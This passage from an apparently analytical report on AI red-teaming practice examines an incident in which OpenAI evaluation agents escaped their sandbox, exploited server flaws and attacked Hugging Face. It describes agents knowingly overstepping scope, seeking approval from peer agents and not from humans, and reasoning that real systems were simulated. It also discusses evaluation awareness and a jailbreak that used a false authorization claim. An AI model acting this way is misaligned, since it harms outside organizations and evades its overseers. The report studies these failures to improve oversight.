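Many agents recorded that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One concluded that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using its access to Hugging Face but decided not to delete or restart any machines. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, including one that wrote, "We can notify? No user," but found none that tried.

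Agents asked each other for permission in something like an approval process, although none of them had the authority to approve anything. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and posted a request for "team_CONSENT_or_VETO" on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent appears to have obeyed. In a different case, an agent noted that nobody on the board had posted a hold and took this as permission to try some cloud credentials.

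### "Ours" and "authorized"

Deconfliction usually involves checking whether activity belongs to a test. On June 27, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alert to an ExploitGym run. That finding was falsely reassuring, because nobody seems to have established whether OpenAI had authorized what the agents were doing.

OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, so the reassurance is an inference. The mistake would have been easy to make, because ExploitGym instructs agents to hack, and a hacking alert can look like a sign that the test is going well. But the agents had permission to hack only the practice targets, which did not include the package server.

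With a human red team, "it's ours" is usually a good enough answer, because the testers have read and agreed to the ROE. Even then, it can be true but insufficient. The fake retirement-plan email in 2014 really was an Army test, but the commander had sent it on his own authority, without asking the people who ran the plan it imitated. With agents, responders need to ask both questions every time.

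| | Authorized | Not authorized |
|---|---|---|
| **Ours** | The test is going as planned. Let it continue and keep it secret. | The test has broken its own rules. Stop it, find out what it has reached and warn the owners. |
| **Not ours** | Someone else is doing permitted work, such as maintenance or another test. Keep out of each other's way. | Treat it as a real intrusion. |

On June 27, the activity was OpenAI's but not authorized, and the staff handled it much as if it were both.

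OpenAI could have permitted attacks on the package server, since it ran the server. In a DoD test, the authorizing official would decide whether to accept the new risk this created. At OpenAI, the on-call staff in effect accepted it when they advised against stopping the run. By July 11, the agents were attacking Hugging Face, which only Hugging Face could have authorized.

Responders can settle whether activity is authorized by checking whether its target is in the written scope. An agent's written reasoning can help, and in this case some of it included an accurate description of the limit. But responders shouldn't accept an agent's belief that it has permission, or the lack of a hold on the message board, as proof of authorization.

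### What could have changed the outcome

Three practices from conventional testing might have helped: a shared register of tests and incidents, a trusted agent at the other company, and a stop rule. Hugging Face didn't know about the evaluation, so the closest thing to a trusted agent it could have had was a standing contact who could answer questions about tests in confidence.

| Date | Shared register | Contact at the other company | Stop rule |
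|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, disallowed internet access | Keeps the sighting on record for later responders | Useful only if OpenAI had noticed the misuse of Hugging Face accounts | Pauses the run and prompts a search for others like it |
| June 27, alert traced to the evaluation | Connects the alert with the May sighting | Little use, since the alert concerned OpenAI's own network | Stops the run two weeks before the break-in |
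| July 5–7, server compromised, then testing resumes | Shows leaders the whole pattern | Little use | Delays the restart until OpenAI can explain the agents' behavior |
| July 8–13, agents online and inside Hugging Face | Might tell Hugging Face whom to call | Might end the attack sooner | Works only if someone notices |
| July 16–17, Hugging Face discloses and OpenAI calls | Might reveal the link | Might reveal the link | Too late for Hugging Face |

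A stop rule would probably have made the most difference on June 27. If any attack on a system outside the written scope had automatically stopped the run, the on-call staff would not have had to judge whether the attack was serious enough to justify stopping. OpenAI might also have discovered the compromised server about a week earlier. The agents would still have looked for ways out, though, and might have escaped in a later run. After testing resumed on July 7, agents were back online within about a day.

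For the same reason, July 7 was the last good opportunity. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, which would be a reasonable basis for resuming after an ordinary security fault. But after agents have attacked the test's own equipment, testing should resume only when someone can explain why they did it and what would stop them from doing it again.

A register inside OpenAI could have put the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage in front of the same people. A register shared between companies is less certain to have helped. METR reports that Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. With a register, Hugging Face could have looked up the server and called OpenAI. But much of the later activity passed through other people's machines, which no register would have listed. Hugging Face could also have repeated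 the mistake of June 27 if it had seen in the register that OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation and concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

If Hugging Face had found the name of the OpenAI server by the July 17 call, a contact who knew about the evaluation could have connected it to the attack three days earlier. This would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack was already over, but it would probably have led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym before the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

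None of the three practices would have helped much on the night of July 11, when the agents spread through Hugging Face within hours and OpenAI did not know anything was wrong. A stop rule works only if a person or a piece of software notices the event that triggers it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but a monitor can more easily catch an incident that its developers have already studied. An alert also does not guarantee that anyone will stop the run. The right people received the alert on June 27 and let the run continue.

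### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which some tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. OpenAI also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now defining which behavior staff must escalate and who can pause a test, isolate systems or have affected companies notified. It has also added a rule for pausing when staff can't quickly rule out a real problem.

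The explanation of why the agents looked for a way out is convincing, but the word "unexpected" is harder to accept. By July 7, agents had already used a message board, reached the internet without permission and taken over the package server, and OpenAI's staff had seen evidence of all three. The staff had good reason to expect that some agents would try to leave the sandbox again, though they could hardly have predicted that 700 would join an attack on one company.

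Early critics said OpenAI had disclosed too little. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives wanted more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he also wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defense. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, five weeks after the announcement.

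State officials focused on oversight. In a letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week. OpenAI's own timeline gives a slightly longer gap of eight days between the start of the break-in and the alert on July 19. Later in August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". This goes too far, because OpenAI had monitoring and its responders investigated. The more serious failure was that they let the run continue after finding the source.

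### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

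The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how the company found out. The complaint says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that the company's own alert on July 19 started the investigation, and that OpenAI then approached Hugging Face. The two versions may differ partly over what counts as finding out, since OpenAI had known about the intrusion since at least July 17 but did not know that its own agents were involved.

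California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If the figures are right, outsiders have seen only about a third of the incidents they would need to judge whether the Hugging Face incident was as rare as OpenAI suggests.

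*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed findings, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Other labs may well have the same problem, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped its run on June 27.

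California bases its case on two laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because it concerns rights shared by a community or a large number of people, while the known harm from the break-in fell mainly on a few companies and their users. The state argues that OpenAI's practices put the wider public and critical infrastructure at risk.

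The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The other demands could cost OpenAI much more. California wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a court order. As of early December 2026, the case was still in its first weeks and the allegations were unproven.

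## What the provider and the model should know about the test

A conventional red team has to decide which defenders know about its test. An AI evaluator also has to consider the provider, which watches for abuse and may ban the evaluator's account during the test, and the model, which may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

### Three kinds of evaluator account

An evaluator who gives no notice opens an ordinary account and attacks the model as a criminal might. Only an unannounced test covers the whole product, including whether the provider notices the abuse and how quickly it responds. But if the provider bans the account on the second day, the evaluator learns something about the provider's monitoring and very little about the model. The evaluator may also be unable to cite a policy that permitted the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for instance, covers technical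 flaws in the company's information systems and excludes adversarial testing of its models.

With a registered account, the provider knows who the evaluator is and keeps monitoring the account, but agrees not to ban it. The evaluator may then be testing a different system from the one users get. An analyst may not investigate an alert marked "evaluator", or the provider may have moved the account to different filters.

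It would be better to register the account with one or two people outside the abuse team, who would act as the provider's trusted agents. If an analyst decides to ban the account, the agents would record the decision and the time, then let the test continue. The provider should also confirm in writing that the account has the same model and filters as a customer's.

An exempted account has some protections switched off. It suits an evaluator who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, or to learn what the model can do without its filters.

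| Account | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | The product as an attacker meets it, including bans | Anything the evaluator would have found after a ban |
| Registered and monitored | The model, its filters and, if analysts don't know about the test, detection | The effect of a ban; possibly the normal system, if the provider treats the account differently |
| Exempted | Weaknesses in particular safeguards, or the model's full abilities | How hard an attack would be for someone without the exemption |

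### The government tests of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute used exempted access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers had unreleased versions of the safeguards, as well as models with some guardrails removed. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor models, and OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts.

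The two sides met about once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would have had none of this help. By the end, the testers set off many moderation flags while developing attacks that worked against the full set of safeguards, so OpenAI expects that it would have noticed and eventually banned a criminal who tried the same thing.

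That is a reasonable inference, but the test could not confirm it with bans switched off. Suppose each flag has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, and an attack takes 60 flags to develop. An ordinary account would have about a 5% chance of surviving (0.95⁶⁰). At 0.5% per flag, it would have about a 74% chance. OpenAI could have measured the chance of a ban per flag by recording each ban its system would have imposed, without carrying it out.

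CAISI's testers got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand how it was built, and later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought neither was exploitable. They then combined the two with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

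Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defenses. The testers also saw how Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content, scored each attempt. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases. One attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the flaw it exploited.

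Both descriptions come from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Still, the improvements they describe are specific, and outsiders with ordinary accounts probably could not have found as much in the same time. The arrangement worked well for repairing safeguards, but it was a poor way to estimate how long an attacker would need to defeat them.

### Verified access for security work

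Providers now also give special access to people who want to use a model to test other systems. OpenAI launched its program in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that is hard to judge, since the person asking might want to fix the code or break into it.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members who pass the basic checks get fewer refusals. Those in the highest tiers can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to accept more security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

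Verification is worth little if a criminal can steal a verified account. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. (Yubico sells such devices.)

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
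|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

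An in-house red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can present an accreditation such as CREST's. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognized certificates and evidence of recent work. Red Team Access is therefore more open than CBEST, though a researcher working alone can't get it.

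Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI may likewise limit access for customers whose use it can't see. This gives providers a way to catch a verified member who turns to crime, but details of a client's weaknesses may then be stored on the provider's servers. The client should agree to that in the ROE.

These programs don't solve the problem of the evaluator's account. Anthropic adjusts its cybersecurity safeguards by member tier, so a test run from a verified account would not show how the model behaves for the public. The safeguards for biology and other subjects stay in place, so the program doesn't help evaluators measure what the model knows about pathogens.

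### Claims of authorization

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The hackers had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem in July 2026. Its security team needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what an intruder had done. The team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

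Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company.

Attackers with a false story thus got help that real defenders could not get. The model accepted the attackers' lie, but in the defenders' case the material triggered the safeguards, and the same filter might still have blocked them if the model had been more trusting. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that models should trust people more, or less.

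A model can't check a claim of authorization because everything it knows about the user reaches it through the conversation or the tools the user has connected. A criminal can make the same claim as an honest tester and attach a convincing letter. A police officer who doubts the letter can phone the people named in it, as the deputies in Iowa did. A model with a phone tool could call them too, but a criminal could supply the number.

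A user's claim to have authorization is weak evidence, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask a model for help with an attack are criminals. If 95% of the honest users and 90% of the criminals say they have authorization, criminals make up 9.5% of those who say so, barely less than the original 10%. If the provider instead checks identities, and 95% of the honest users but only 5% of the criminals pass, criminals make up about 0.6% of those who pass.

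Identity checks outside the conversation are therefore the best single remedy, but knowing who someone is doesn't establish what that person may attack, which was the point in dispute at the Iowa courthouse. A provider could also ask for proof that the customer controls the target. When a member links a cloud account, Anthropic already requires them to run a command that shows they administer it. For a test on a client's systems, the client would have to supply the proof. The provider could then load the approved targets into the software around the model, so that enforcing the limits wouldn't depend on whether the model believed the user.

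Neither check helps much in an emergency unless the customer completes it beforehand. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access program only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is longer than the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face. Providers could offer hospitals, utilities and companies like Hugging Face verified status before an emergency.

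Hugging Face concludes instead that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure. This is a sensible fallback that works even if a provider has an outage or refuses. But it needs hardware and staff that a small organization may not have, and attackers can download the same model. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

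### How often models recognize a test

Testers can mostly keep a test secret from human defenders by not telling them about it, but a model may be able to infer that it is being tested. UK AISI asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a software framework for AI agents, to find out what it could about its sandbox. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Some of the clues were domain names that staff had left in the network settings.

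*EvalDetectBench* is the best recent measurement of evaluation awareness across several companies' models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of ordinary use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model has an 89% chance of rating the evaluation as more test-like. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

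The method has weaknesses. The scores varied with the choice of question and with which company's model had written the transcripts of ordinary use. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they measured whether a model can recognize a test, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. They treat the result as an upper limit, assuming the models answered honestly.

Models sometimes bring up the test themselves. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded. But evaluators can't rely on a model to write such thoughts down. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests of Claude Mythos Preview, even where the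 model had written nothing about it.

Making tests more realistic makes them harder for models to recognise, but only up to a point. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. UK AISI reports that its improved set-up removed most of the clues in the environment that this was a test, and that models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. When asked, they could still identify the alignment tests, probably because few real jobs offer such a convenient chance for sabotage.

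### What recognition does to the results

Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. Let *r* be the share of test runs that a model recognizes, *a* its rate of bad behavior in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The test measures

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

If a model recognizes 80% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of those but in 10% of the rest, the measured misbehavior rate is 2.8%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real use, the true rate there is about 9.6%, more than three times as high. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, recognition doesn't distort the measurement.

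The evidence on whether they are equal is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarizes joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers. Stating at the start of each prompt that it was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models.

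By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed written statements of awareness in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. That finding is less reassuring if awareness can affect a model without appearing in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. It seems safest to assume that the effect of awareness depends on the model and the task, and to measure it each time.

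A model that believes it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. It may also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator tested a frontier model but declined to assess its alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Declining is better than giving false reassurance, but it would usually be more useful to publish the results along with how often the model recognized the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the alignment results alongside the findings on awareness.

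### Whether to tell the model

A test can go wrong when evaluators tell the model something false about it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the environment, the internet was available, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

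Anthropic at first mostly blamed the false instructions, but after closer study concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry and repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When researchers showed the outputs from that run one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment about the outputs of only about 1% of its actions.

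Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but they did not stop the model. When a line in the output stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route.

Reminding the model of the scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The reminder stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Stating the scope once, at the start of a run that lasts many hours, will probably do little.

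Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) sets out practices for outside organizations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Every prompt should state what is in and out of scope, phrased as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if a flaw in the sandbox lets the model reach the internet, but the claim becomes false, and the model may conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the test.

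A model should therefore always know its scope, and anything the evaluator tells it about the environment should be true. Whether it should also know that it is being tested depends on the test's purpose. There is usually little reason to hide a test of maximum ability, but announcing a test of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking would defeat the purpose, as the drop in bias in *Value Leakage* suggests.

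Honesty is also an argument for telling the model about a test. During a test in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening", as Fortune (2025) reported. This remark is weak evidence that the model has preferences that matter morally. If models have such interests, deceiving them needs a justification, as deceiving people in a psychology experiment does. Human defenders learn the truth when a secret test ends, but testers usually have no later chance to explain it to a model.

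Developers want a model to stop when somebody tells it that a target is real. If evaluators routinely insist that elaborate fictions are real, a model has less reason to believe the warning when it is true. Mythos 5 treated signs of the real internet as parts of a very detailed simulation, which is what evaluators had been working to build.

If evaluators announced every test, nobody would learn how models behave without an announcement. Evaluators could instead give a general notice, as in some DoD assessments. Developers could tell a model that some of its work will be a test, that it will often not know which, and that it should treat every system as real unless its instructions name that system as a practice target. This notice is true in every conversation, so it doesn't reveal any particular test. It probably won't be enough without training, given how readily Mythos 5 explained away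 the evidence.

If it is safe, it is also worth running part of the test twice, once after announcing it to the model and once without announcing it. A large difference in the results would mean that the model's behavior depends on what it thinks is happening. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognized the test both times.

Limited disclosure can be adapted for the provider. One or two people there should know about the test, and the ROE should record which protections they have switched off. Secrecy is an unreliable way to get natural behavior from a model, because even if the evaluator doesn't announce the test, the model may have worked out that it is being tested.

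## Findings the test was not looking for

A red team that reads files and watches network traffic will sometimes find things nobody asked it to look for. In the fictional health agency example, the team found a real intruder. It could also have found an employee's threats, a patient's letter to a lawyer or a secret document on a shared drive.

Under the U.S. Army's *Communications Security Monitoring* (2011), a red team reports its findings only to the unit that requested the assessment, and that unit decides who else may see them. But a collateral finding, one the test was not looking for, often has to go quickly to someone else, so the team needs to know whom to call before the test starts.

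### What government red teams must do

DoD's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Monitoring* (2018) governs how DoD listens to its own communications to learn what an enemy could pick up, and it includes a rule on evidence of crime. The version it replaced (DoD, 2007) also applied that rule to "readiness testing" of information systems. The DoD instruction for red teams has no rule of its own on crimes or private messages and refers teams to Cyber Command's standing ground rules.

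The Army's regulation is more useful here because much of it explicitly covers red teams and penetration testers. The Army lists a later edition from January 2013, so some details may have changed.

An Army team that notices signs of a real intruder must immediately contact the people responsible for the system and the regional computer emergency response team. It may not investigate, and once it has told them, it must stop watching the suspected intrusion. The administrators and the response team then work out whether the intrusion is real, and bring in criminal investigators and counterintelligence.

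The Army is stricter with the penetration testers in its Computer Defense Assistance Program. They must stop all activity when they detect an intruder, and may return to the affected network only when an emergency response team allows it.

Testers who find an intruder are sent away because following the intruder around the network could alert the intruder or mix the testers' own traces with the evidence. They also can't chase the intruder onto other people's machines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012) requires DoD organizations to coordinate with Cyber Command before they act on an incident outside the department.

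Lawyers also get involved when a team finds evidence of a crime. If an Army red team opens an email in which a soldier describes a plan to sabotage a fuel depot, the senior team member present reports it immediately. Testing stops on the network or device where the team found the email, and resumes only after the commander or the investigators have finished, the soldier no longer has access, and the commander has approved.

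The team leader keeps the material separate and protects it as at least Confidential. Investigators who want it must consult a military lawyer, ask in writing and sign a receipt. Within 24 hours of handing it over, the red team's commander must notify the Army's intelligence chief, who tells the general counsel. The notice omits the names of the people in the messages. Nobody may use the results in a prosecution without first consulting the Army's senior lawyers. The 2018 DoD instruction likewise requires that evidence of a significant crime go to the commander or a law enforcement agency, with prompt notice to the general counsel.

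The Army also bars red teams from supporting criminal investigations, and bars credentialed law enforcement and counterintelligence officers from joining red teams. Without these limits, an investigator who lacked grounds for a search could ask for a red team test instead, because people who use DoD systems have consented to monitoring.

The duty to report covers serious crimes, such as sabotage and threats to life. The Army forbids using a test to enforce its limits on personal use of work systems, so a tester who finds that an officer runs a football pool from the office should leave it out of the report.

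Teams usually don't have to pause a test when they come across private communications. They must use the least intrusive methods they can, and take special care to avoid or filter out messages between patients and doctors, clients and lawyers, or chaplains and the people who confide in them. Penetration testers in the assistance program may not read users' files or email, but red teams may search stored data because they are trying to find out what an enemy could learn from it.

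Under the Army's time limits, teams that monitor communications may keep recordings unrelated to their purpose for no more than 30 days, unless the recordings concern a crime. They must destroy their working materials 30 days after the final report, though a commander can allow up to 30 days more. If a team accidentally picks up a radio conversation from outside DoD, it must stop listening once it realizes this. It may note the frequency to avoid it in future, but not who was speaking or what they said.

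Under DoD (2023), an organization with classified information on a system not approved to hold it ("spillage") must contain the problem and, where the rules require it, report the loss to law enforcement or counterintelligence. DoD (2023) also refers to separate national rules on spillage. Incidents that involve personal data go to the organization's senior privacy official.

The Army makes an exception to its rule that test results serve only security purposes when somebody has disclosed classified information knowingly, willfully or negligently. A commander may then use the results to discipline that person. The commander must consult a lawyer and request specific messages in writing, and the red team must report the handover within five working days. Once the team has officially reported the disclosure to the commander, testing stops on the affected system, as it does for a crime.

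### Flaws in other people's software

An AI evaluator outside government has no regional response team to call, but if it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it can follow a well-established practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and publishes afterwards. If the flaw affects several makers, the finder can ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

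OpenAI followed this practice on July 6, 2026, when it told JFrog about a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software that agents had exploited. Responders had found the damage only the day before.

That was quick, but ten days had passed since the agents first used the flaw. If responders had asked on June 27 how the agents were getting through the server, JFrog might have heard about it more than a week earlier. Other companies that used the software presumably had the same flaw during that time.

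After testing resumed, agents exploited other previously unknown flaws in the same software, and by July 13 they had taken control of the rebuilt server. OpenAI reported these flaws too and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the patches.

When an agent exploits an unknown flaw, the evaluator needs to tell the maker about the flaw and tell whoever can stop the test that the agent went looking for it. It would also help to tell the maker that an agent found the flaw and that similar agents are still running, because they may find more.

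The evaluator also has to find any copies the agent has made. On July 19, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Earlier agents had also copied one of the server's signing keys to an outside site. A human tester can normally say where their notes are, but finding an agent's copies requires searching the logs.

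Disclosure becomes harder when a model finds flaws faster than people can check them. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. These organizations were looking for flaws, but what they found could still surprise the volunteers who maintain a free program that the organizations use.

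Suppose a model finds 1,000 suspected flaws in one program, and its maintainers can check 20 a week. Checking them all would take 50 weeks, but under a common convention, the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 13 weeks. By then the maintainers would have checked about 260 reports, and publication would expose any real flaws among the other 740 or so.

If the finder checks the reports first and ranks them by severity, the maintainers could deal with the worst 60 in three weeks. It would also be fairer to start the 90 days for each flaw when the maintainers have the capacity to look at it. A criminal with a similar model could find the remaining flaws in the meantime, which is a good reason to send proposed fixes with the reports or to pay for more maintainers. But publishing all the flaws at once would only help the criminal.

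### Personal data and other people's records

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. These facts don't establish whether the agent was being tested or doing ordinary work, so the case shouldn't count as a failed evaluation without further evidence.

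The distinction affects who was supposed to be supervising the agent, but either way the government needed to know details such as which records the agent had opened, where any copies were and whether the way in was still open.

A delay of about three months could mean that nobody noticed the breach, or that somebody noticed and didn't report it. Better monitoring would address the first problem, and a deadline for telling the owner would address the second. In the Hugging Face case, better monitoring would have mattered more, because OpenAI told the company on the same day it made the connection.

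Data breach laws usually place the main duty to notify on the organization responsible for the data, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The ROE for an agent should therefore set a deadline for telling the owner of any outside system the agent enters. Twenty-four hours after confirming the entry seems reasonable, even if the investigation has barely begun, because the owner can change passwords and preserve logs without waiting for the full findings.

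Personal data can also appear in a model's answers without any break-in. A model might repeat a real person's phone number from its training data, or a customer-service agent might show one customer another's order. The provider is responsible for dealing with the first kind of leak, and the deployer for the second.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the leaked order fairly clearly. The organization responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It is less clear how this applies to a phone number that a model has memorized.

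In both cases, the evaluator can follow the Army's approach to private conversations. Once one or two examples have established the problem, the evaluator should stop collecting them and record the prompt and the kind of data, not the data itself. Looking up the phone number to see whether it is real would only spread it further. The provider can search its own training data instead.

### Outputs that are dangerous or illegal to keep

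Many evaluations are designed to elicit dangerous answers, and their evaluators should have a plan for handling them. Unexpected ones are harder to handle, as when a tester checking whether a shop's chatbot gives improper refunds gets usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

What the tester should do next depends mostly on contracts and on providers' reporting channels, which can be confusing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new reporting system, compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Google's vulnerability reporting program, for instance, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. OpenAI has several reporting options that may cover the same problem. The ROE should name a contact at the provider for dangerous content even if nobody expects to need one.

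The provider needs the exact prompt, the model version and how the tester accessed the model, but not the dangerous answer in an ordinary email. If an expert must judge whether the instructions in that answer would work, the safest course is to keep one encrypted copy and let the expert read it where it is stored. This makes the result harder for outsiders to verify, but a second expert could inspect the same copy.

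Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it without access to any secrets. How this applies to model-generated text is unsettled. An evaluator usually can't tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is accurate, and an expert with a security clearance who confirmed it might reveal a secret by doing so.

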